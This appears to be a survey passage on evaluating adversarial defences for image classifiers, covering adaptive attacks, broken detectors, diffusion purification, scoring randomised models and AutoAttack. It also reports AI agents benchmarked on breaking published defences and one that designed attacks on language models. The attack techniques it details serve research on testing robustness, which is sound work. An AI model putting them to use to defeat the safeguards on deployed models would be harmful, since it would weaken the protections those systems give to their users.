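An attack can be white-box without being adaptive. An evaluator who runs PGD on a defended network with a library's default settings has full access, but hasn't adapted the attack to the defence. More computation doesn't make an attack adaptive either. Against the defence that rounds the one-pixel image, PGD started from the original image fails after any number of steps, while an attacker who knows about the rounding can use BPDA and succeed in two.

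Adapting can also mean replacing a gradient-based attack with one that needs only the model's predicted labels. Some defences require little adaptation. An adversarially trained network with usable gradients, for example, has no unusual parts, so a well-tuned standard attack may be enough to test it.

### Why a robustness claim requires them

A claim of 60% robust accuracy means that the classifier labels 60% of the test images correctly under every perturbation within the budget, no matter how or when someone finds it. If a researcher reads the paper, spends a month designing an attack and breaks half of those images, the claim was already false when the paper was published.

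A fixed list of attacks can't test a claim of robustness well, because a defence may stop those attacks and no others. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues informally state that for any attack, somebody can build a defence that prevents it without being robust. The rounding defence, for example, prevents PGD without being robust. Designers seldom build such a defence on purpose, but they may end up with one if they keep adjusting their design until the usual attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that other researchers had soon shown the evaluations of most proposed defences to be incorrect or incomplete.

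### How to build one

Tramèr and colleagues read a defense's paper and source code and guess why the original attack failed. They write a loss function to test that guess, run an attack with it, and use the results to improve the attack.

Often a single component of a defence causes an attack to fail. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied combines many small networks, each of which answers a yes-or-no question about the image. The defence picks the class whose list of correct answers is closest to the networks' answers. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so their attack had clearly failed. The code passed each network's output through a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and later took logarithms twice. These operations made the gradients numerically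 unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed them for the attack and used the margin loss, accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each wrong class in turn, used five random starts and kept any adversarial example they found along the way.

The loss has to cover the whole defence. This is hardest when the defence includes a detector, which rejects images that look suspicious, because the attack then has to fool the classifier and get past the detector with the same perturbation. Adding a loss term for each goal is the obvious approach, but the terms can work against each other. A simpler way is to choose an ordinary image x_t from another class and minimise

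‖z(x + δ) − z(x_t)‖²

where z gives the logits. If the logits match those of an ordinary image, a detector that looks only at logits has nothing to object to.

Tramèr and colleagues used this loss to attack The Odds are Odd, the noise-based detector that had done well against Mahmood and colleagues' transfer attacks. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier labels with abnormal confidence, while the Carlini–Wagner attack produces images so close to the decision boundary that noise changes their label. The detector can catch both kinds, and its designers claimed a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With matched logits, the detector caught 17% of the attacked images in one configuration and 10% in another. After Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the loss over the noise (the EOT technique), it caught none.

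They also recommend keeping the attack as simple as possible, because a simple attack is easier to repair when it fails. Another detector they studied rejects an image if noise changes the prediction too much, or if an attack on the image needs too many steps to change its label. The first test catches images near the boundary and the second catches images far from it. The designers had attacked it with a sum of four loss terms, which is very hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues did the following instead:

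1. Run 100 steps of PGD to get a misclassified image with high confidence.
2. Take the midpoint of the line from that image to the original, and run both tests on it.
3. If it resists noise but is too far from the boundary, move towards the original. If it is too close to the boundary, move back. Halve the remaining segment each time.
4. Stop when a misclassified image passes both tests. If a point fails both, start again with a new image from step 1.

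This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections.

### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used their ℓ2 attack, always aiming for a chosen wrong class, and considered three attackers. The first doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows everything, including the detector's weights. The third knows how the defender trained the detector, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data.

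Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them. One of these, which looks at the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images made by simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of clean images.

For an attacker who knows everything, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial". If D is the detector's logit, which is positive when it rejects the image, the extra class gets the score

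(D + 1) · (highest logit of the classifier)

The picture of a cat has logits of 4.1, 3.8 and 0.2. If D is 0.5, the extra class has the highest score, 6.15. If D is −0.5, the extra class scores 2.05 and "cat" has the highest score. An ordinary targeted attack on the merged function therefore has to fool the classifier and the detector together. The table gives results for five detectors, with average ℓ2 distances to the adversarial examples. The attack on the dropout detector succeeded on 98% of images.

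| Detector | Dataset | Caught when the attacker was unaware | Distance without detector | Distance with detector, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| separate network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| kernel density (similarity to training images) | MNIST | most | 2.05 | 3.81 |
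| dropout (random parts switched off) | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The first two rows show that a high detection rate means little when the attacker isn't trying to avoid detection. Both detectors caught at least 98% of those images, but an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it with only about a tenth more distortion. Kernel density estimation forced a much larger increase on MNIST, where people could begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 it was useless, because it rated 80% of adversarial examples as more typical than the originals.

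The dropout detector classifies the image about 30 times, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and rejects it if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a merged function like the one above, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. The function measured variation using probabilities, which had already caused trouble as a loss in the original Carlini–Wagner attack. They then averaged the logit-based loss over several copies of the network, each with different parts switched off. If all the copies classify the image as the target class, the answers hardly vary. Both attacks were adaptive and used the same knowledge, so an evaluator who stopped after the first could have reported in good faith that the detector resisted an adaptive attack.

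One method for detecting adversarial images worked on MNIST only because of how the dataset was made. It checked for unusual activity in directions along which clean images barely vary. In MNIST, these directions were mostly the border pixels, which are almost always black in clean images but which ordinary attacks change slightly. On CIFAR-10, clean and adversarial images no longer differed in this way.

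Five of the ten detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one they had not completely broken. To evade it, they had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much, but the changes were still invisible.

### Thirteen defences that had mostly passed adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, from three leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the papers included an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues found no explicit adaptive analysis in at least three.

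Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to show that all thirteen defences were substantially weaker than reported. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random, but they didn't leave out any that withstood their attacks. Three of the defences failed for quite different reasons.

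The k-Winners-Take-All defense masks gradients. In each layer of a network, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, which makes the logits jump. The designers intended these jumps to make the gradient useless. They reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an adversarially trained version, tested against attacks with 20 to 40 steps and transfer attacks from a separately trained copy.

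Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps of PGD against a network that used k-Winners-Take-All. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A plot of the margin showed why. The margin was flat over very short distances and jumped between them, so the gradient at a point described only the tiny plateau around it. They then estimated the average slope over a much wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The same network would have been far more robust with adversarial training and no k-Winners-Take-All.

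**A search that stopped too early.** Another defence trains several networks together and rewards them for spreading their probabilities differently over the wrong classes, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all. Nothing in it masks gradients. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 and had run many attacks, but the main ones took only ten steps of ε/10, barely enough to reach the edge of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues made these changes one after another:

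| Change to the attack | Share still correct |
|---|---|
| original attack | 48% |
| steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| three starts per image | 7% |
| another attack, which follows the boundary inwards from a misclassified image | 5% |
| that attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Most of this is careful tuning rather than adaptation in the strict sense. Similar attacks also tend to fail in the same cases, so the designers gained little by running many gradient attacks. Breaking the last few images required an attack with a different search method.

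Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector network per class. Each learns to give high scores to real images of its class and low scores to attacked images of other classes. One version of the defence predicts the class with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this version to withstand attack. The designers' own attack used a plausible but incorrect objective, maximising the highest score among the wrong classes.

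Suppose the true class scores 2.0, the best wrong class scores 1.0, and the defence rejects anything below 1.0. One perturbation raises both scores by 1.5, to 3.5 and 2.5. Another lowers the true class to 1.4 and raises the wrong one to 1.5. Only the second fools the defence, but the designers' attack would choose the first because it maximises the wrong class's score, and 2.5 is higher than 1.5. Even if the attack always found the maximum, it could therefore miss an adversarial example.

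The replacement attack targets each wrong class in turn. It raises the target's lead over the highest other score until the target is slightly ahead, then raises the target's own score to avoid rejection. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. A second version of the defense uses a separate classifier to make the prediction and a detector to check it. Its accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

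### Objections to the requirement

Real attackers may know much less than this. Carlini and Wagner tested that argument by training two copies of the "extra class" detector, each on half of the training images, and using one to attack the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had a detector. An attacker with the weights needed a distance of only 2.26, so secrecy did help the defender, but nearly all of that benefit came from hiding the network rather than from the detector. Against kernel density estimation, an attacker with a separate 5% of the training images did as well as one with full knowledge.

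A company may still have good reasons to keep a defence secret. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that complex and secret safeguards have protected users, but point out that they also prevent researchers from running rigorous adaptive tests. A designer who relies on secrecy can legitimately claim robustness only against attackers who don't know the defence, and that claim no longer holds if the details leak.

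Without a proof of robustness, somebody can always demand one more attack, which is another complaint about the requirement. An evaluator can still give reasons for stopping, as Tramèr and colleagues did after reducing the accuracy of asymmetrical adversarial training to 37%. The defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. Maximising a detector's score with no limit on the perturbation produced recognisable pictures of its class, as happens with other robust networks. The attack was also simple, and increasing it from 100 to 200 steps with ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. These findings make 37% a well-supported upper limit on the defence's accuracy under attack.

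The best-supported objection is that designers are badly placed to break their own defences. They have little reason to keep trying once an attack fails, and their attack may rest on the same assumption that makes the defence look sound. Many of the thirteen cases fit this description, and designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Designers should still run the test, since they know the code best and would have caught some of these failures by running their attacks for more steps. But somebody else should repeat it, which requires the code. In 2017, the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not released their code. By 2020, the designers of all thirteen defences had published it or supplied it on request.

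### Automated search

Automating evaluation might solve part of this problem by removing the evaluator's stake in the result. But Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool, however sophisticated, would be able to evaluate every defence.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate the routine part. They noticed that most adaptive attacks combine a few kinds of components: a basic attack with its settings, a change to the network that makes it easier to attack, and a loss. Their program searches over combinations:

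1. Attack the network with Auto-PGD while removing layers or replacing their derivatives, and keep the change that helps most. The program uses the altered network only to find perturbations, and always checks them on the real one.
2. Try 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images.
3. Keep the best quarter, test them on twice as many images, and repeat until one is left.
4. Add that attack to the list and search again on the images that survived it. The usual list has three attacks.

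On ten of 24 defended networks, a program that searches for attacks lowered accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more than AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On most of the others, the two were about equally strong, and the attacks the program found typically ran about twice as fast. The large gains were on defences with unusual components. On five leading adversarially trained networks, the results differed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

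For three defences there were also attacks designed by people, whose key techniques Yao and colleagues kept out of the search. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Attack designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| detector based on the classifier's confidence | 77.6% | 39.5% (26.9% with eight attacks) | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.16% |
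| detector with the noise and step-count tests | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |

The search succeeded against the last defence with a fairly weak version of PGD. Stronger attacks made the classifier too confident, which triggered the detector.

The program can also find options that a person might overlook. For a network with thermometer encoding, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 18.5% when the backward pass skipped the encoding, and 3.7% when it used a small network trained to imitate the encoding. But the search can only combine the components it is given, and it needs enough time. On another k-Winners-Take-All network, at 4/255, it lowered accuracy only to 63.6% under the usual limit of a few seconds per image for each attack. With 30 seconds, it lowered accuracy to 17.7%.

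### AI agents

Language models can write new attack code, so they aren't restricted to a fixed set of components. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could break published image defences. The best group of agents broke 87% of textbook-style defences but only 37% of defences in real research code. The best single model named in the paper, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%.

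Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe the test in an earlier version of the work. The textbook-style set has 24 defences from an online course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. The real set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. For each defence, an agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

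That criterion is lenient in one way, because an attack can meet it while leaving 40% accuracy on a defence whose true robust accuracy is zero. No attack can meet it on a classifier that is robust enough, so even a perfect attacker might not score 100%. The real set includes a few adversarially trained networks, and the best of those that Yao and colleagues tested kept more than 57% accuracy under every attack they tried.

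The early version also reports where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on real code, had to complete four tasks in order. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run on a given image, made 22 of them differentiable, found useful one-step attacks on 13 and broke 11 with many steps. More defences therefore dropped out before the model had usable gradients than afterwards. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. Ordinary software work thus explained much of the gap in results between textbook and research code.

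These 2025 figures almost certainly understate what agents can do now. The models tested have long been superseded, and the software skills that limited them have improved a great deal. Nobody seems to have published benchmark results for newer models. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues report that an AI agent designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and they argue that any new defence should at least survive attacks found this way.

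### A decade of slow progress

Rando and colleagues argue that research on adversarial attacks has moved slowly even on the problem that is easiest to state, small perturbations bounded by a norm. In this setting, the limit on the attacker and the measure of success are clear, and attacks can follow gradients. Yet after ten years the problem remains largely unsolved, and many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

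Rando and colleagues expect language models to be harder to test than image classifiers. There is no agreed limit on what an attacker may type, and people disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Companies also change their hosted models without notice, so a second team often can't repeat an adaptive test on the same system. Some researchers reply that newer models are visibly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but think it reflects fewer ordinary failures, with little improvement in the worst case. For research aimed at understanding, they recommend precisely defined problems such as norm-bounded attacks.

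Progress in robust image classification has been slow but measurable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best attacks leave the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues with about 44% accuracy, and the adversarially trained network that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked in 2026 with about 67%.

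## Defences that clean or randomise the image before classifying it

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and modify the image before classification. PixelDefend, JPEG compression and random resizing all work this way, and BPDA and EOT were enough to defeat them. Newer versions use much larger generative models, which probably makes them the hardest defences to test. The attacker has to compute the gradient through the whole cleaning process, which may run a large network a hundred times and add new random noise at each step. Evaluators with limited memory are tempted to approximate the gradient, and limited time leads them to use few attack steps and few images.

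### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. It can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure:

1. Mix the incoming image x with random noise z to get √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. The more noise, the smaller α.
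2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model in many small steps (100 for CIFAR-10), each of which also adds a little new noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, and the noise typically changes a pixel value about five times as much as an 8/255 perturbation could. The noise is meant to hide the perturbation before the model restores a normal picture. The amount of noise is a compromise, because too much would also hide the subject of the picture.

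Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise shrinks the statistical difference between clean and attacked images, but not that the difference is small enough at the noise level they chose. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *ADBM* that it often isn't.

DiffPure works with any existing classifier and needs no training against a particular attack. Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data.

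### Four ways to get the gradient

Ordinary backpropagation stores every layer's output from the forward pass. If the defence runs the diffusion network 100 times, that takes about 100 times as much memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps on a graphics processor with 40 GB. Evaluators have tried four ways round the problem:

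- BPDA skips the purification in the backward pass.
- The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation that retraces the denoising. It needs very little memory and is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The gradient is exact for the shortened process and approximate for the real one.
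- Checkpointing stores only the picture after each denoising step and recomputes the rest, one step at a time, during the backward pass. It gives the exact gradient and costs about one extra forward pass.

Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method to compute gradients for attacking DiffPure. Lee and Kim attacked the same defence with PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random runs at each step. DiffPure kept 81.5% accuracy when the gradients came from BPDA, 74.4% with the adjoint method and 46.8% with a surrogate process. The adjoint method should give exact gradients, but it lowered accuracy much less than the surrogate process, which only approximates them.

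With surrogate gradients, accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, about 17 points higher than under PGD. Lee and Kim therefore recommend testing these defences using PGD with averaged gradients, computing the full gradient if it fits in memory and using a surrogate if it doesn't.

### DiffPure's figure over four years

Later evaluations of DiffPure produced different accuracies under attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a loss term that disrupts the denoising at intermediate steps, and reduced accuracy to 46.9%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used checkpointing, which should have made the attack stronger, but reported a higher accuracy of 62.1%. Li and colleagues also used checkpointing and got 45.8% with 200 steps and 20 random runs per step. Doubling either the steps or the runs made no real difference.

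*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) identifies errors in the earlier gradient code that help explain the disagreement. One arises because a standard software library rounds the time of each denoising step slightly differently from the code that recomputes the step in the backward pass. The mismatch grows with every step. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image with the usual 100 steps, the resulting error was as large as the gradient.

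They found another error in the code for *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which ran the purification in short steps but computed gradients as if the steps were twice as long. Most evaluators had also averaged the gradient over too few random runs, typically 10 to 20, although it kept getting steadier up to about 64.

The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for two sizes of classifier. I have placed the 2024 figure of 45.8% with the larger classifier because the paper that reports it compares it with earlier results for that classifier.

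| Gradient used | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| adjoint method (2022) | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| surrogate process (2023) | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| added loss term (2023) | 46.9% | |
| checkpointing (2024) | 62.1% | 45.8% |
| corrected checkpointing (*DiffBreak*) | 48.1% | 35.2% |

In the last row, the 48.1% comes from an attack of only ten steps and is no lower than the surrogate's figure from 2023. The 35.2% comes from up to 100 steps and a stricter way of counting successes. On the larger classifier, with everything else equal, surrogate gradients gave 43.8% and the corrected ones gave 39.5%, so correct gradients lowered the figure by about 4 points compared with a good approximation. The largest single drop came earlier, when Lee and Kim abandoned the adjoint method, and much of the later drop depends on how one scores a classifier that gives random answers.

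### How to score a random classifier

If a classifier is deterministic, one wrong answer proves that an image is vulnerable. A random classifier may get the same image right on one run and wrong on the next, so robust accuracy has to use a probability:

(1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of P[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

P is the chance that a single run gives the right label. An evaluator can estimate it by running the classifier many times on each attacked image. Many papers used one run per image, which gives a noisy estimate for each image but a reasonable average over a large test set.

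Two other scores combine several runs on the same image. One counts the attack as successful if any run is wrong, which suits an attacker who can submit the image repeatedly. The other takes a majority vote over the runs, which suits a defender who is willing to run the defence several times on each image. The next table shows how much the scores can differ for one attacked image. Each entry is the chance that the defence passes the test.

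| Chance that one run is wrong | One run | All of 11 runs right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 31% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30% | 70% | 2% | 92% | over 99% |
| 60% | 40% | under 0.1% | 25% | 2% |

Voting helps the defender when a single run is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong. Kassis and colleagues measured both effects on DiffPure with the larger classifier, using 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

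| Runs per check | Correct on every run | Correct by majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| 128 | 17.6% | 47.7% |

The same defence therefore has a robust accuracy of 17% or 48%, depending on the rule. (The slight rise in the middle column is one image.)

The middle column probably exaggerates the attack's effect. The evaluators checked for success after every step, for up to 100 steps, so the attacker had up to 100 chances even in the first row. An image that the classifier gets wrong on 2% of runs has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs, even without an attack. Kassis and colleagues measured the 89.1% accuracy on clean images by running each image once. A fair baseline would submit the clean images as many times as the attacked ones.

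Whether an evaluation should count repeated attempts depends on the threat model. A login system can block a user after ten failures, but a spammer can send the same picture to a filter as often as they like. Wang and colleagues argue that testing each image only once understates the risk from resubmission. Kassis and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy DiffPure with a single run per image, and recommend a majority vote over several runs instead.

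Majority voting also makes attacks easier to compare, because it reduces the effect of luck. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that concentrates on the random runs most likely to fail. With corrected gradients, it left 38.3% of images correctly classified by a majority of ten runs, against 39.5% for the ordinary attack, a difference of three images out of 256. Under the any-failure rule the gap was larger, 10.2% against 17.2%. Kassis and colleagues attribute this gap to chance, but it amounts to 18 images, which is more than I would expect from chance.

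Randomness inside the network can also make it look more robust than it is. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that injected noise raised a network's accuracy under ordinary PGD, but the noisy network did worse than the plain one when the attack averaged gradients.

### Purifiers that consult the original image

GDMP is a variant of DiffPure that keeps pulling the picture back towards the input while it removes the noise. This guidance is meant to preserve the subject, but it gives the attacker a second route into the result. Lee and Kim compared three versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

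| Guidance | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| pixel differences | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| structural similarity | 74.0% | 6.9% |

The three versions look equally robust under BPDA, but the stronger attack shows that guidance seriously reduced robustness. An evaluator who used only BPDA to choose between them would have missed this.

MimicDiffusion generates the picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The original paper reported 92.7% and 92.3% accuracy under attack for the two sizes of classifier. But the guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, and standard software doesn't keep the information needed for that by default. The attack used in the paper omitted the only path from the pixels to the label. When Kassis and colleagues restored that path, accuracy by majority vote over 128 runs fell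 to 25.8% and 27.7%, well below DiffPure's.

### Compression as a purifier

Lossy compression discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation. JPEG failed as a defence years ago, but the idea has returned with learned compression models, which use neural networks to encode and rebuild the image. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The table gives accuracy under ten steps of PGD at ε = 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The black-box attack used the classifier's gradients and ignored the defence. The learned BPDA attack replaced the defence in the backward pass with a second network trained to imitate it.

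| Compression model | No attack | White-box PGD | Black-box | Learned BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 59.5% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% | 44.9% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 59.8% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior is a very clear case of gradient masking. White-box PGD had no effect, while an attack that used no knowledge of the defence lowered accuracy by 30 points. Räber and colleagues also replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, and PGD did no worse. For the other three models, the attack using the true gradient was the most effective of these, as expected if the gradient carries real information.

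"Realism" here means how closely the rebuilt images resemble natural photographs, not how closely each one matches its original. A high-realism model fills in plausible texture where compression has removed the original texture. HiFiC is a more realistic relative of Hyperprior, and CRDR's realism is adjustable. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes these defences hard to attack, and that gradient masking doesn't explain the difficulty. As evidence, they show that the loss around an image is no bumpier at high realism than at low, and that the defences fail almost completely at both settings when the budget is large enough.

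I find the comparison between settings more convincing than the absolute figures, because ten steps is a weak test. On 5,000 images, still at 4/255, more steps gave:

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

The high-realism version is still more accurate under attack at 400 steps. This is partly because it is more accurate on clean images, but it also keeps a larger share of that clean accuracy (31% against 17%). Räber and colleagues used the ten-step result to call CRDR comparable to diffusion purification and adversarial training, but at 400 steps its accuracy is well below the 28% to 33% they list for two older adversarially trained networks. They did not test diffusion-based compression models, which are the most realistic, because doing so would have taken too much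 computation.

### Optimising for each image

Purification belongs to a broader group of defences that do extra computation on every image at test time, often by running an optimiser or solving an equation. Croce, Gowal and colleagues reviewed this group in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). None of the defences they studied improved significantly on ordinary robust networks, and some weakened the network they were meant to protect.

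Lee and Kim show that a defence can appear to help or harm robustness depending on how the attack computes gradients. SODEF passes the classifier's internal features through an equation designed to settle at a stable point. Without SODEF, the underlying classifier has 53.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With SODEF, accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.8% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 49.3% when it used direct backpropagation, so changing only the gradient turned a gain of about 4 points into a loss of about 4. DISCO, which predicts clean colour values for each pixel, did worse, with 47.2% accuracy under BPDA and 0% under an attack with direct gradients.

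In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence partly inspired by the human eye that combines information from the image at several scales. They claimed that it beat the leading models on RobustBench. Räber and colleagues report that Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues then used adaptive attacks to show that the model was still very vulnerable.

### What is left, and what it costs

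DiffPure with a majority vote is still partly robust. It keeps 47.7% accuracy at 8/255 against an attack that uses corrected gradients averaged over 128 runs, while an undefended classifier would get zero. There is some evidence that this robustness doesn't come only from the denoising computation being too long to attack. When Li and colleagues replaced DiffPure's denoising with a version that adds no new noise along the way, robust accuracy was 41.2% with 100 denoising steps and 41.4% with a single step, which is easy to differentiate.

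Purification is slow, which also makes it slow to test. On a data-centre graphics processor, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.3 seconds to purify one small CIFAR-10 image once and 26.5 seconds to purify 128 copies for a vote. Each step of the attack on 128 copies took about 53 seconds. At that rate, 100 steps take an hour and a half per image, and the full test set of 10,000 images could take 20 months on one processor, so these studies use a few hundred images. A result of 47.7% measured on 256 images has a standard error of about 3 points.

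The vote also doesn't protect against attacks that aren't limited by the norm. Kassis and colleagues built a second attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them with a measure of visual similarity instead of ε. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 3.1% under a majority vote of 128. The attack uses a different threat model, so this result doesn't lower the figure at 8/255.

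Other purifiers have higher reported accuracy under attack but have been tested less. Li and colleagues retrained the diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations as well as noise, and gained 4.4 points over DiffPure on average under their own attack. Lee and Kim purify each image eight times, with more noise in the later rounds, and take a vote of ten results. They reported 55.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested this defence only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, not with one designed for it. In a small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced its accuracy to around 20%. The defence took over an hour to process 100 images, more than 7,200 times as long as the classifier alone, whereas CRDR only quadruples the running time.

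Adversarial training is still the better choice on CIFAR-10, where a good adversarially trained network keeps more accuracy at 8/255 than DiffPure does with a vote, and needs only one pass through the classifier. Combining the two approaches doesn't seem to help. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained network more robust, but under Lee and Kim's attack, purification lowered one such network's accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%. Räber and colleagues added CRDR as a preprocessing step to eleven top models from RobustBench, and accuracy fell for every one of them.

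## Standard test suites and leaderboards

DiffPure's published accuracy varied with the gradient code and the rule for counting failures, which makes it hard to compare with other defences. For deterministic classifiers, researchers avoid much of this problem by running the same set of attacks, usually AutoAttack, on every network and collecting the results in one leaderboard, usually RobustBench.

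### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 so that evaluators would have no settings to choose. It runs four attacks in this order:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps from one start.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. The targeted version of FAB, also for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
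4. Square Attack, in one run of 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, so more robust networks take longer to test. Scionis and colleagues counted about 200 forward and backward passes per image on a network with no ℓ2 robustness, and 7,566 on one that kept 77% accuracy under attack. The second figure equals nearly 10,000 passes for each surviving image.

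An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose two attacks each break 40 images out of 100, and 25 of these are the same images. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Together they break 40 + 40 − 25 = 55 different images, so the combined robust accuracy is 45%. The combined figure is lower because it uses the worst result for each image, whereas taking the lower of the two overall scores would still give 60%.

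The gain is often small in practice. On the 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best single attack left 44.3% accuracy and all four left 44.0%. On another network, targeted DLR left 29.7%, FAB left 29.1%, and the full set left 26.9%. The stronger reason for using four attacks is that any one of them can fail badly. The table covers 49 deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested:

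| Attack | Networks where it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper | Largest gap behind the best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 70 points |

### Re-testing published defences

For 48 of 49 networks from recent conference papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from running 200 steps of PGD from each of 180 starts.

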